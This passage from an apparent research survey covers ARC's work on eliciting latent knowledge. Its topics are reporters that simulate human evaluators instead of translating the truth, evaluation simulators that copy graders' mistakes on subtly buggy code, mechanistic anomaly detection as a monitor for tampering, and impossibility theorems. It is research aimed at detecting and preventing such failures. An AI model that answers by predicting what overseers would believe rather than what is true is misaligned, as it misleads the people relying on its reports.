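Hubinger found a way to express the change as a prior, which Christiano had worried might be impossible. His construction draws the parameters again and uses the old values wherever training should treat something as fixed. By his calculation, this improves the honest model's position against the attack by a factor of two. He suspected that repeating the construction would give any factor one liked, but hadn't done the analysis. One step requires drawing uniformly from all possible models, which is probably impossible with a neural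 network, because even uniformly random weights tend to produce simple functions. He hopes that the original adjustment to training has the same effect as the prior.

### A model of people who understand nothing

Hubinger considers the case where θ₂ describes people who understand nothing. The exception for questions that people can't understand then applies to every question, so the heads never have to agree and the condition holds automatically.

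This model of people can't reproduce the training data, so training won't select it. It still causes a problem because it limits the saving, which can never exceed the description length of the simplest θ₂ that satisfies the condition. If a person who understands nothing takes 10 bits to describe, agreement saves at most 10 bits, while *f*⁺ takes 800. The attack doesn't depend on Hubinger's approximation, because it uses only the direction in which the inequality always holds.

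A variant does fit the data. *f*⁺ needs a detailed model of people only for questions about people, so the breaker can use the detailed model for those questions and the model that understands nothing for all the others.

Hubinger judged this essentially fatal to the version that tests every input. The builder can avoid the problem by returning to the training data, but then the attack that predicts half of each video applies.

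He thought the most promising fix was to require the heads to agree on all questions about "basic" facts, instead of asking what the person understands. Someone would have to define those facts without referring to a model of people, which he thought "doesn't actually seem that difficult". This seems to conflict with his earlier remark that a check independent of the model of people would presumably have to be quite large. The definition must be short but cover enough questions to determine how people use language, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

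### Questions with more than one honest answer

A commenter raised a different problem, which would remain even if the accounting worked. A question about how many chairs are in a room has one right answer, but a question about how to design a chair has many true answers, and choosing among them requires knowing what the person asking would find useful. To always make the same choice as *f*⁻, *f*⁺ seems to need something close to a prediction of that person, which it was meant to replace.

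Christiano answered that he wouldn't train on exact answers anyway, but would penalize only clearly worse ones. *f*⁺ would then only have to give answers that looked plausible by the standards of *f*⁻. Harder questions could go to a debate that used *f*⁺ to settle the plain facts. The commenter replied that this moves the difficulty to the judge, who might also just be predicting human judgments. Hubinger was more hopeful that a model trained on questions with one right answer would also answer other questions honestly, if developers could be confident they had obtained *f*⁺. Christiano thought there were "bigger fish to fry", since other problems were very likely to make the whole family of approaches fail.

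### Whether deduction behaves like inference

By December 2021, the logic engine had mostly disappeared from ARC's work. Christiano and colleagues had discussed deduction in propositional logic in an earlier draft of their report, but found that it made no qualitative difference. As they saw it, each deduction acts like an update in an approximate inference algorithm, and an honest reporter still has to learn what the engine's statements mean. They gave only rough arguments for this and said they would want to check it after dealing with simpler cases. In a footnote, they concede that it is less obvious how their arguments extend to models that aren't probabilistic.

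The main counterexample carries over to the logic engine, since the vault with Lee needs no probabilities. The counterexample about size also carries over, because *f*⁺ needs a long definition of a diamond if the axioms describe atoms. The careful robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal has a counterpart too, because a short proof that Lee will say "yes" can exist long before anything determines where the diamond is.

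Some of the details change, however:

- **Consistency.** The tables of a Bayes net always define a valid probability distribution, as long as the arrows form no loops. Requiring a net to be consistent therefore rules out nothing and saves no bits, so the attack that uses consistency works on the logic engine but not on the net. The attack that predicts half of each video works on both.
- **Undecided statements.** Exact inference gives every variable in a net a probability. A logic engine with limited time may hold axioms that imply the diamond is gone without ever deducing it. *f*⁺ then can't report the theft, though this is ignorance and not a failure by ARC's standard. Only approximate inference has a similar gap, so the comparison depends on the word "approximate".
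- **Suspicious correlations.** In the Bayes net example, the human simulator gave itself away by dividing the safe-looking scenes between tampering and a successful defence. A logic engine might deduce only Lee's single answer. If Lee always credits the defence, the human simulator never reports tampering, and there is no correlation to detect.
- **Computing time.** On the Bayes net, a penalty on computing time offered some hope, because the human simulator had to do its own inference. *f*⁻ only looks up something that the engine has already deduced.

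ARC's claim holds for the basic failure, but a builder who relied on correlations or computing time would do worse on the logic engine. The difference in computing time isn't due to logic itself, since a Bayes net with a variable for Lee's answer would have the same shortcut.

Christiano and colleagues describe a kind of reasoning that they expect to need new methods. Partway through a forecast, a predictor might train a small model, for example to simulate some objects faster. That inner model could contain knowledge that the outer one lacks, expressed in concepts that differ from one input to the next, so the reporter would have to learn a new translation each time. It might learn each one by the naive method and end up with a new human simulator each time. This can happen with deduction or with Bayesian inference, so switching between the two test cases doesn't avoid the problem.

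Neither test case is meant to describe a network literally, and finding out how trained networks handle logic requires experiments. When a reader questioned the Bayes nets in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), the reply called them "conceptual handles" for thinking about how a predictor might work.

### Why ARC gave the reporter its own model of people

The shortcut through Lee's answer depends on the engine already containing a model of people, an assumption that ARC later dropped. *f*⁻ is short because it can reuse that model, and the two-head method works by making the same model shorter to specify. The human simulator in the ARC report instead has its own copy of the human's Bayes net. Christiano's formulas in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* had already taken this approach.

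Christiano and colleagues consider reuse almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. They made the change mainly because preventing reuse wouldn't solve the problem. A reporter that can't access the predictor's model of people can learn its own, and doing so may still be simpler than translating honestly. A method that deals with this reporter has to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably also deal with one that reuses the predictor's model, since the two otherwise behave much alike.

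Another counterexample needs fewer assumptions. In it, a predictor forecasts only how proteins fold, and its world model contains no people. A reporter with its own model of people takes 600 bits to specify, and an honest translator takes 800. The two-head method saves no bits here because the predictor has no model of people to fill in, so the honest translator still loses by 200 bits. In the vault example, the predictor has to model anyone who appears on camera, so the method at least has a model of people to fill in.

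ARC did keep the idea of using one set of parameters for two purposes. Christiano and colleagues point out that the later penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors has almost the same structure as the two-head method. The bits used to specify *f*⁺ in the two-head method help to describe people, while the bits used to specify the reporter in the later penalty help to describe the whole predictor, whether or not it contains any people.

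## Checking objectives on a simulated world or a very small network

Whoever writes a Bayes net or a logic engine for these arguments also chooses how many bits each reporter takes, such as 800 for a translator and 600 for a human simulator. A simulated world leaves less room for such choices, because its rules, once fixed, determine how objects behave and how much work it takes to find one. Christiano and colleagues added such a world in an appendix to their report because their story about diamonds and cameras was imprecise, and they wanted to show that the argument still holds in a more exact version.

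### Cells and objects

They chose the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Every cell in its grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbors. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead. Some patterns behave like objects. A square of four live cells never changes, while a glider, made of five live cells, reappears after four steps one cell further along a diagonal.

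The predictor in this test case tracks every cell. It conditions on its observations as in the four-variable Bayes net, but over whole histories of the grid instead of rows of a table. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and they think in terms of objects. They know five specific kinds of object, of 3 to 13 cells each, and call anything else "active" or "stable". Their rules are rough statistics. For example, an active region becomes stable on 10% of steps and sends out a five-cell object on 2%.

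Every question has the form "How likely is it that this object is at this place at this time?" In slightly simplified form, the two reporters answer it like this:

```
human_inference(observations):
    start from human_prior()
    delete every object history that would give other observations
    rescale the rest to sum to 1

direct_translator(beliefs, question):
    pattern = convert_pattern(question.object)
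    answer = 0
    for each cell history in beliefs:
        if pattern is at question.place at question.time:
            answer += beliefs[cell history]
    return answer

human_simulator(beliefs, question):
    answer = 0
    for each cell history in beliefs:
        guess = human_inference(counts(cell history))
        for each object history in guess:
            if question.object is at question.place at question.time:
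                answer += beliefs[cell history] * guess[object history]
    return answer
```

The direct translator looks up which cells make up the object and searches the predictor's histories for them. The human simulator reduces each history to the counts people would see, then computes what people would conclude from those counts.

In the published pseudocode, `human_inference` calls the predictor's prior instead of the human's, evidently by mistake. It would therefore return histories of cells, which contain none of the objects that the questions are about. Anyone who ran the program would have noticed the error immediately, which is a good reason to use test cases that run. This program can run only on very small grids, however, because it lists every possible history. A computer can list the roughly 34 million starting positions of a 5 by 5 grid, but not the 2¹⁰⁰ of a 10 by 10 grid.

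### Soup that looks like a wall

Xu's earlier version, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, has a clearer case in which the reporters disagree. People see one frame every 10⁸ steps, and each pixel is the cell count of a square 10⁷ cells wide. They divide the world into gliders, still life (which never changes) and soup (which churns unpredictably). They don't know that some soup can regulate its own cell count, so when they see its constant count, they conclude that it is still life. The human simulator therefore answers "still life", while the direct translator answers "soup".

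Suppose people want to know whether a region is empty. They send a glider through it to see whether it comes out, and they protect the glider's path with thick walls of still life. An adversary turns part of a wall into self-regulating soup, gets through and moves the glider. People who rely on the human simulator still believe their walls are intact, so they trust the result.

Honest answers can also be baffling. People in this world have never heard of glider guns, which are patterns that keep producing gliders, so they mistake them for soup. They consider it practically impossible for one patch of soup to produce a billion gliders, but the direct translator's answer will be that they should expect a billion gliders.

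Xu also used the example to check an objective. Let *C* be the map from the AI's states to the human's, *P*′ the AI's rule for moving a state forward in time and *P* the human's. One could train *C* so that translating and then forecasting gives the same result as forecasting and then translating:

*P*(*C*(*s*′)) = *C*(*P*′(*s*′))

This is close to the condition that de Blanc used for his corridor. In the Game of Life, a useless solution is to translate every state into the empty grid. An empty grid stays empty, so both sides are always equal. Even if developers ruled out that map, a loss that penalizes uncertainty would still favor whichever parts of the human's model are easiest to forecast. *C* might, for instance, encode the AI's entire world as the memory of a computer inside the human's world.

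### How the costs grow with the size of an object

Xu's human simulator, like the one on the logic engine, needs few extra bits because it reuses what the AI has already learned. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this reuse. They treat most of the functions in the pseudocode as simple and compare the two that might not be, `convert_pattern` for the direct translator and `human_inference` for the human simulator.

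`convert_pattern` has to store every cell of every object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. They write that the human's rules about objects grow more slowly. Suppose there are five objects of *n* cells each, the translator needs 5*n* bits, and the human's rules need 2,000 + 20√*n* bits. The translator is then simpler than the human simulator for objects of up to about 490 cells, but not for larger ones. With objects of 10,000 cells, the translator needs 50,000 bits and the human's rules need 4,000.

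Christiano and colleagues assume the slower growth without deriving it. The assumption is plausible for a glider-like object, since "moves diagonally" is equally short whether the object has five cells or five million. But large patterns can also do more complicated things. Some are working computers, and people might need many rules to describe how those behave. The comparison also needs a condition on the translator's side, because a pattern with many repeated parts has a much shorter description than a list of its cells. For the five objects that people know in the test case, a few hundred bits would store the patterns, so the direct translator may well be the simpler reporter there. Christiano and colleagues say only that the order could reverse for large objects.

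Their argument about computing time is similar. The translator has to compare every cell of a pattern, while people's observations supposedly become coarser as objects grow, which keeps human inference fast. They also assume that computing the observations from the cells takes little time. Yet adding up the live cells in a region takes time proportional to the number of cells, just as matching a pattern does. The assumption is fair if the predictor has already counted the cells for its forecast and the reporter can reuse the result. But in the pseudocode, the human simulator counts them again for every history, so its speed advantage over the translator could disappear.

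### Finding a glider by explaining a coincidence

ARC later used the Game of Life to illustrate a method that needs neither a reporter nor a penalty. In the example, scientists have two sensors, A and B, each of which watches one cell and fires at every step when that cell is alive. B is 25 cells from A along a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to get from one to the other. The scientists don't know the rules of their world, only that each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% of 0.1% of steps, or 0.0001%, but this happens on 0.01% of steps, which is 100 times as often.

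The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they don't know that it consists of five cells. They train a model to generate realistic sensor readings, and it reproduces the coincidence. Suppose the model works by filling a large grid at random, with one cell in ten alive, and running the rules for 1,000 steps. Something in the model's calculations must then cause the coincidence, and the scientists search for it.

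They begin with the crudest calculation, which treats all cells as independent. A cell has exactly two live neighbors with probability 14.9% and exactly three with probability 3.3%. After one step, the chance that it is alive is therefore

0.1 × (0.149 + 0.033) + 0.9 × 0.033 ≈ 4.8%

Repeating this gives 0.7% after two steps. The method is inaccurate because neighboring cells soon become strongly correlated, and it doesn't explain why A and B would fire together. A better calculation takes the chance that A and B fire together by coincidence and adds the chance that five cells form a glider in the right place, which passes A and meets nothing before reaching B. This predicts about 0.004%, 40 times the figure for independent sensors and two fifths of the observed rate.

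This explanation also works as a glider detector. The next time B fires 100 steps after A, a program checks whether the five cells appeared in the model's grid and whether their path was clear. If both are true, a glider caused the coincidence. Nobody had to label any gliders, and the scientists don't need to understand the explanation as long as the program can evaluate it.

Other patterns might occasionally cause the same readings. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and a different pattern accounts for the rest. The scientists accept any explanation that accounts for at least 99.9%, and they raise an alarm if an acceptable explanation doesn't cover the new case. An explanation that mentions only gliders is acceptable, so cases caused by the other pattern set off the alarm.

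Unfortunately, a glider from a glider gun also sets off the alarm, because the explanation includes gliders forming by chance at the start, and a gun makes them differently. ARC hoped to solve this by requiring an explanation to account for the usual correlation, A firing in the new case, and B firing in the new case. With luck, every such explanation would include a glider that passes A and continues to B, wherever it came from. If two unrelated events had set off the sensors, an explanation could account for each separately, and the alarm would still go off.

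A harder problem is that every new case has some rare feature, such as a particular combination of live cells at the start. If one restricts the glider explanation to cases without that feature, it still accounts for almost all of the correlation but doesn't cover the new case, so the alarm always goes off. Preferring the simplest explanation might prevent this. ARC hoped instead to find a form of explanation that doesn't allow such restrictions, but hadn't found one.

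ARC also considered what the method would count as a strawberry. The properties of strawberries occur together because of their shared evolutionary history, so an exact, machine-assembled atomic copy wouldn't count. ARC came to see this as correct, and said that the same method wouldn't accept killing a person and replacing them with a perfect copy. A reader replied that such a replacement would be fine.

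### From reporters to explanations

In the vault, the regularity might be that a diamond visible in one frame is almost always visible in the next. During training, this happens because the diamond stays where it is. If a thief covers the lens with a photograph, the footage looks the same but has a different cause. A method that finds the usual cause could raise an alarm whenever that cause is absent, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. It doesn't train anything on people's answers, which is how a human simulator usually arises. But it detects only that something unusual has happened, and even that depends on finding explanations inside a large network.

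The Alignment Research Center described its research in this period as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs, with formal verification, which proves properties of programs. It also needed a way to judge explanations. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that a good explanation should let an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

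The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC does not formally define. It may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose that a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, that the only available argument supports an average output of 0, and that the algorithm tests 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic algorithm must give an estimate of 100/2ⁿ until it is provided with an argument that the other outputs should also be 1.

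Such reasons can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the disaster once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each from about a million samples and multiply the estimates.

ARC conjectures that a short enough explanation always exists, and calls this the matching sampling principle. An explanation could just contain the average itself, so the full version gives the network a second, randomly chosen input, and the algorithm has to estimate the average for each value of that input. In a more practical version, another program monitors the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it, in roughly the same time.

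### Random networks

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on language models with one to four layers, in which methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling. ARC then turned to simpler, untrained networks with random weights. These have no concept of a diamond and no human to simulate, so they can't be used to test which reporter an objective would select. But unlike with a sketched Bayes net, researchers can run such a network billions of times to find the right answer, then count the operations a method needs to get close to it.

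*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to every result, by default ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the average output for one particular set of weights when the network's inputs are random numbers from a bell curve.

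A single neuron requires no sampling. If its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by 0.006. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many inputs, and the sum is again close to a bell curve. The method therefore carries a description of the distribution from layer to layer. It starts with averages and correlations and can add higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve.

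For a fixed number of layers, a network *n* neurons wide and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only *n*/ε², provided that the simple functions are polynomials and the target error is small enough. At a width of 256, they compared it with sampling using ReLU:

| Hidden layers | Result against sampling with the same computation |
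|---|---|
| 2 | error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | error 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | worse than sampling when the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The errors in the table are mean squared errors. The method also did well on rare events, estimating probabilities of around two in a million to within 30% with about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would contain such an event only about 1% of the time.

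One part of the work comes closer to testing an objective. Ordinary training might never sample a rare disaster, so the network wouldn't learn to avoid it. If developers could calculate the average loss from the weights instead of from samples, they could train the network to reduce that average. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees cover random networks and not partly trained ones.

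Depth remains a problem even in untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says the methods break down as networks get deeper, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the contest moved from networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep to ones 1,024 wide and 16 deep, with entries due by October 17, 2026.

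### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats random networks as the base case of something like a proof by induction, in which each training step would be an inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so a method that tracks only the low-order ones misses them. An explanation would have to specify which ones matter, and ARC doesn't yet have a general way to produce one. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights had been trained.

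Trained networks can test whether researchers can work out what a model's parts do. With a Bayes net this is already known, because whoever builds it labels the variables, and the direct translator only has to look up the right ones. In a trained network, gradient descent determines what the parts do. Researchers who probe networks trained on board games at least know which facts about the board to look for. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which researchers must work out how accurate each network is from its weights, for networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters.

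ARC has spent most of its time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The smallest of the three it describes has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, so the correct output is the position of the smaller one. For inputs *x*₀ and *x*₁, it effectively checks whether *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ is positive, where the weights *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the weights always lead to the right answer. In the other two, the weights should be equal but are equal only to within about one part in 2¹¹. The network should therefore make a mistake in about one in 2π × 2¹¹ (about 13,000) cases, which is very close to the measured rate.

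The Alignment Research Center (ARC) counts surprise in bits to decide whether this amounts to full understanding. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters adds 14 bits, comparing the weights in the four regions adds 4, and the near-equality in the other two adds 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into training it, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

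The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would already be too inefficient, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. Their method was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network.

The researchers could not turn what they knew about the 432-parameter network into a competitive estimate of its accuracy, because they had no way to handle the errors from their approximations. The network finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, in most cases leaving out one recent number. This is useful because when the left-out number is the maximum, the largest remaining number is the second largest overall. The researchers used this idea to build by hand a network with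 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version.

This failure doesn't rule out a direct translator, which wouldn't need to explain a whole network. But it does make it harder to assume that someone could find the usual cause of a camera image in a model with billions of parameters. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection a major breakthrough.

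Mechanistic anomaly detection has fallen behind the work on estimation. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. ARC has mostly paused this work while it studies why networks do well. He adds that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure in a network and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

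In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes that everything a network does very likely has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

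## Turning a counterexample into a theorem

A counterexample rules out one objective, and the builder can then change the penalty or the data and try again, as entrants did throughout the 2022 contest. A theorem can cover every objective of a stated kind, including those nobody has proposed yet, and a builder can get around it only by violating one of its assumptions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves such a theorem for training that depends only on how an AI behaves.

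### A causal influence diagram for weather reports

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two additional kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and a utility node for the score it receives. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses. The diagram doesn't specify the agent's policy, which is a rule that gives its choice, or a probability for each choice, for everything it might observe.

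Their main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The diagram contains:

- *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃, the reported temperature, rainfall and wind speed.
- *Y*, whether the sun was shining. Arrows run from *Y* to the measurements, because sunshine affects them.
- *Q*, the question.
- *D*, the decision node for the AI's answer, with arrows from *Q* and the measurements.
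- *U*, the utility node, which is 1 if the answer correctly states the measurement that *Q* asks about and 0 otherwise.

A variable is observable for a decision-maker if it is a parent of their decision node, and latent otherwise. No arrow runs from *Y* to *D*, so the sunshine is latent for the AI, which can only infer it from the measurements. The developers see the same measurements, so the sunshine is latent for them too. They can't base a score on it, so there is no arrow from *Y* to *U*.

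The variables that matter here are latent for whoever asks the questions. The AI may observe them directly, or it may draw better conclusions from the same data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its laser measurements to a person who can't interpret them.

The diagram also determines what happens when the environment changes. An intervention replaces the probability distributions of some variables and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the reports come from a hotter country, the average temperature might rise from 10°C to 20°C. Developers can usually train the AI under only a small share of the possible distributions.

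A training strategy consists of an objective that depends only on variables the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data under the available distributions, and an algorithm that trains an initial agent on that data.

### What counts as capable and honest

Formally, an agent is a function that takes an intervention and returns a policy. It is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected score under every intervention. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers score answers against readings from another station. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the faulty reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

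Honesty depends on what the agent believes. Let *M*ᴬ be the agent's own model of the world and *o* everything it observes. The answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = ŷ | *o*), with both probabilities taken from *M*ᴬ.

An answer is truthful if it is correct. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their mistakes, is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues proved that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Their proof uses an earlier theorem that capable agents must learn accurate causal models, so it has the same restrictions as that theorem.

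Under this definition, an honest answer is a single best guess. In the four-variable net for the vault, someone who sees a diamond on camera and knows that a thief got in gives the diamond a one-in-three chance of being gone. The honest answer is still "there", though the owner would much rather have the probability. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers partly because language models usually make plain assertions. Known scoring rules can reward a forecaster for stating true probabilities, but only while somebody scores the forecasts, and developers want an AI that stays honest even when nobody is scoring it.

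### Two goals that training can't tell apart

The main result depends on Lemma 1, which concerns any two utility functions, *U* and *V*. Suppose the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution, but under some other distribution every policy that is optimal for *V* does very badly on *U*. Then if a training strategy with objective *U* may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions, it may output one that pursues *V* elsewhere. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues take an agent that maximises *V* everywhere. It also maximises *U* on the training distributions, so it counts as capable there.

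They apply the lemma to an AI that judges whether code is correct and learns from a human engineer's labels. A new node *E* holds the engineer's verdict, and the AI scores 1 if its answer matches *E*. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that always gives the evaluator's verdict. It generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

Suppose there are three kinds of code:

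| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | correct | correct | correct |
| has an obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| has a subtle bug | correct | incorrect | correct |

If the training data contains only the first two kinds, the engineer makes no mistakes and both agents get a perfect score. Theorem 5.2 covers this situation. It says that if the evaluator is always right in training but wrong under some other distribution, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof goes as follows:

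1. Define one utility that rewards the answer most likely to be true, given what the AI observes, and another that rewards matching *E*.
2. On the training distributions, the verdict the engineer is most likely to give is also the answer most likely to be true. The same policies are therefore optimal for both utilities.
3. Choose a distribution in which all the code has subtle bugs. The utilities now reward opposite answers, and the evaluation simulator gets every case wrong.
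4. Apply Lemma 1.

An engineer who occasionally presses the wrong key doesn't affect the second step, which depends only on the most likely verdict.

Friedl and colleagues describe the simulator as having learned the wrong goal, but the developers actually reward matching *E*, and the simulator maximises that score everywhere. The honest agent, by contrast, would lose points if the engineer went on to grade the subtle bugs. The objective therefore gives no reason to expect honesty outside the training data.

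Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. Mistakes are learnable if the AI's observations would support one best guess about the truth and a different one about the evaluator's verdict. Suppose the engineer misses subtle bugs in 1% of the training code. The honest agent scores 99% and the simulator 100%, so only the simulator is optimal.

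The word "every" holds only if capability means reaching the exact optimum. Real training usually stops short of that, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that scores 99%. For such agents, the earlier calculation in bits is more informative. The proof also relies on a result that requires the AI's observations to determine the answer, a condition missing from Theorem 5.1. The code example meets this condition because the code determines whether it works.

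### How far the impossibility result reaches

Theorem 5.2 depends mostly on the word "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Once the simulator counts as capable, it follows almost immediately that an indifferent strategy may produce it. By the same reasoning, the strategy may produce an agent that answers "banana" to every question outside the training distributions. If regularization prevents such agents, as Christiano and colleagues expected, ordinary training is not indifferent in the sense the theorem requires. A network that starts out as a pretrained language model has further biases. These biases might favour the honest agent or the simulator, and the theorem doesn't help to determine which.

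The theorem also gives no probabilities. A strategy fails to guarantee honesty whether it produces a simulator once in a million runs or every time. Under the rules of the builder and breaker game, one possible failure is enough to defeat a strategy, so the theorem rules out a whole family of moves together. It still applies when the builder changes only the questions, the scoring of answers or the mix of training scenes, if the strategy remains indifferent. AI assistants can help the evaluator judge more scenes correctly, but the theorem applies as long as the evaluator would be wrong under at least one distribution outside training.

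The theorem doesn't cover penalties on a network's internal computation. Friedl and colleagues define an agent only by its policies, so two networks that always give the same answers are the same agent, even if one translates and the other simulates a person. A penalty on complexity or computing time can make training favor one agent over another that fits the data equally well, and then the strategy is no longer indifferent. The penalties in the ARC report have their own counterexamples, some of them weak, and the theorem doesn't strengthen any of those counterexamples.

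The result therefore does little to change Christiano's estimate of even odds that a worst-case solution exists. It makes precise his and his colleagues' 2021 conclusion that labels alone couldn't select the direct translator.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers use the same set of variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This removes ontology mismatch from the problem. The assumption is mostly harmless for an impossibility result, because it makes the developers' task easier and the failure still occurs. But it leaves honesty undefined for an AI that has no variable for a diamond. They ask what an honest answer would be in that case, but leave the question to future work.

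### When one model's variables translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the opposite end, with two agents whose variables may have nothing in common. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his happens to be. Their answer uses two conditions:

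- **Mediation.** Once the latent variable is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy.** Either observable is enough on its own to determine the latent variable.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. Someone could work out the temperature very accurately from either region, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

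The theorem assumes that both Alice's and Bob's latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee a translation if and only if her variable is also redundant. If it is redundant, both observables contain its information. Bob's variable must contain everything the observables share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, because conditioning on either one makes the two observables independent. A guaranteed translation therefore requires Alice's variable to be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

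Exact natural latents don't always exist, because they require a quantity that can be computed from either observable and that accounts for all the dependence between them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove an approximate version of their theorem, with errors measured in bits. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median result, then repeats the process. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median, so by the theorem, the coin's bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

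For the vault, let Alice be the owner and Bob the predictor. If the diamond's presence were a natural latent over two observables, a direct translator for it would have to exist, which Christiano and colleagues couldn't establish in general. But redundancy fails in the scenes that matter. Suppose two cameras are each related to the diamond as in the four-variable net. Footage from either one leaves an average uncertainty of 0.17 bits about whether the diamond is there. Even if mediation holds perfectly, the theorem allows an error of twice that, or 0.34 bits. This is more than the 0.29 bits of uncertainty before anyone looks at the footage, so the theorem guarantees nothing here.

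Other pairs of observables might work better, but the condition itself creates the difficulty, because people hardly need a reporter for a fact they can read off either observable. Requiring people and the predictor to agree on the observables is also a problem, since the predictor is useful partly because it predicts what the camera will show better than people can.

Developers could check some of the conditions on a trained network. To test redundancy, they could train a model to predict a labeled variable from each observable alone, and its average loss would put an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. If a network computes an internal state from *X*₁ and generates *X*₂ from that state alone, the state mediates between *X*₁ and the generated *X*₂ by design. However, the theorem proves only that a translating function exists. The function could be very complicated, and training might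 still select the human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latent variables.

### LawZero's argument for a disinterested predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that its training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

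The predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x*, both in ordinary language, and estimates the probability of *y* given *x* and a fixed dataset. Before training, a program rewrites the data so that every record is true. It states measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and records nearly everything else as a claim someone made, with its source and date. Users can then ask whether the diamond is there, which requires a direct translator, instead of whether a person would say that it is, which requires a human simulator.

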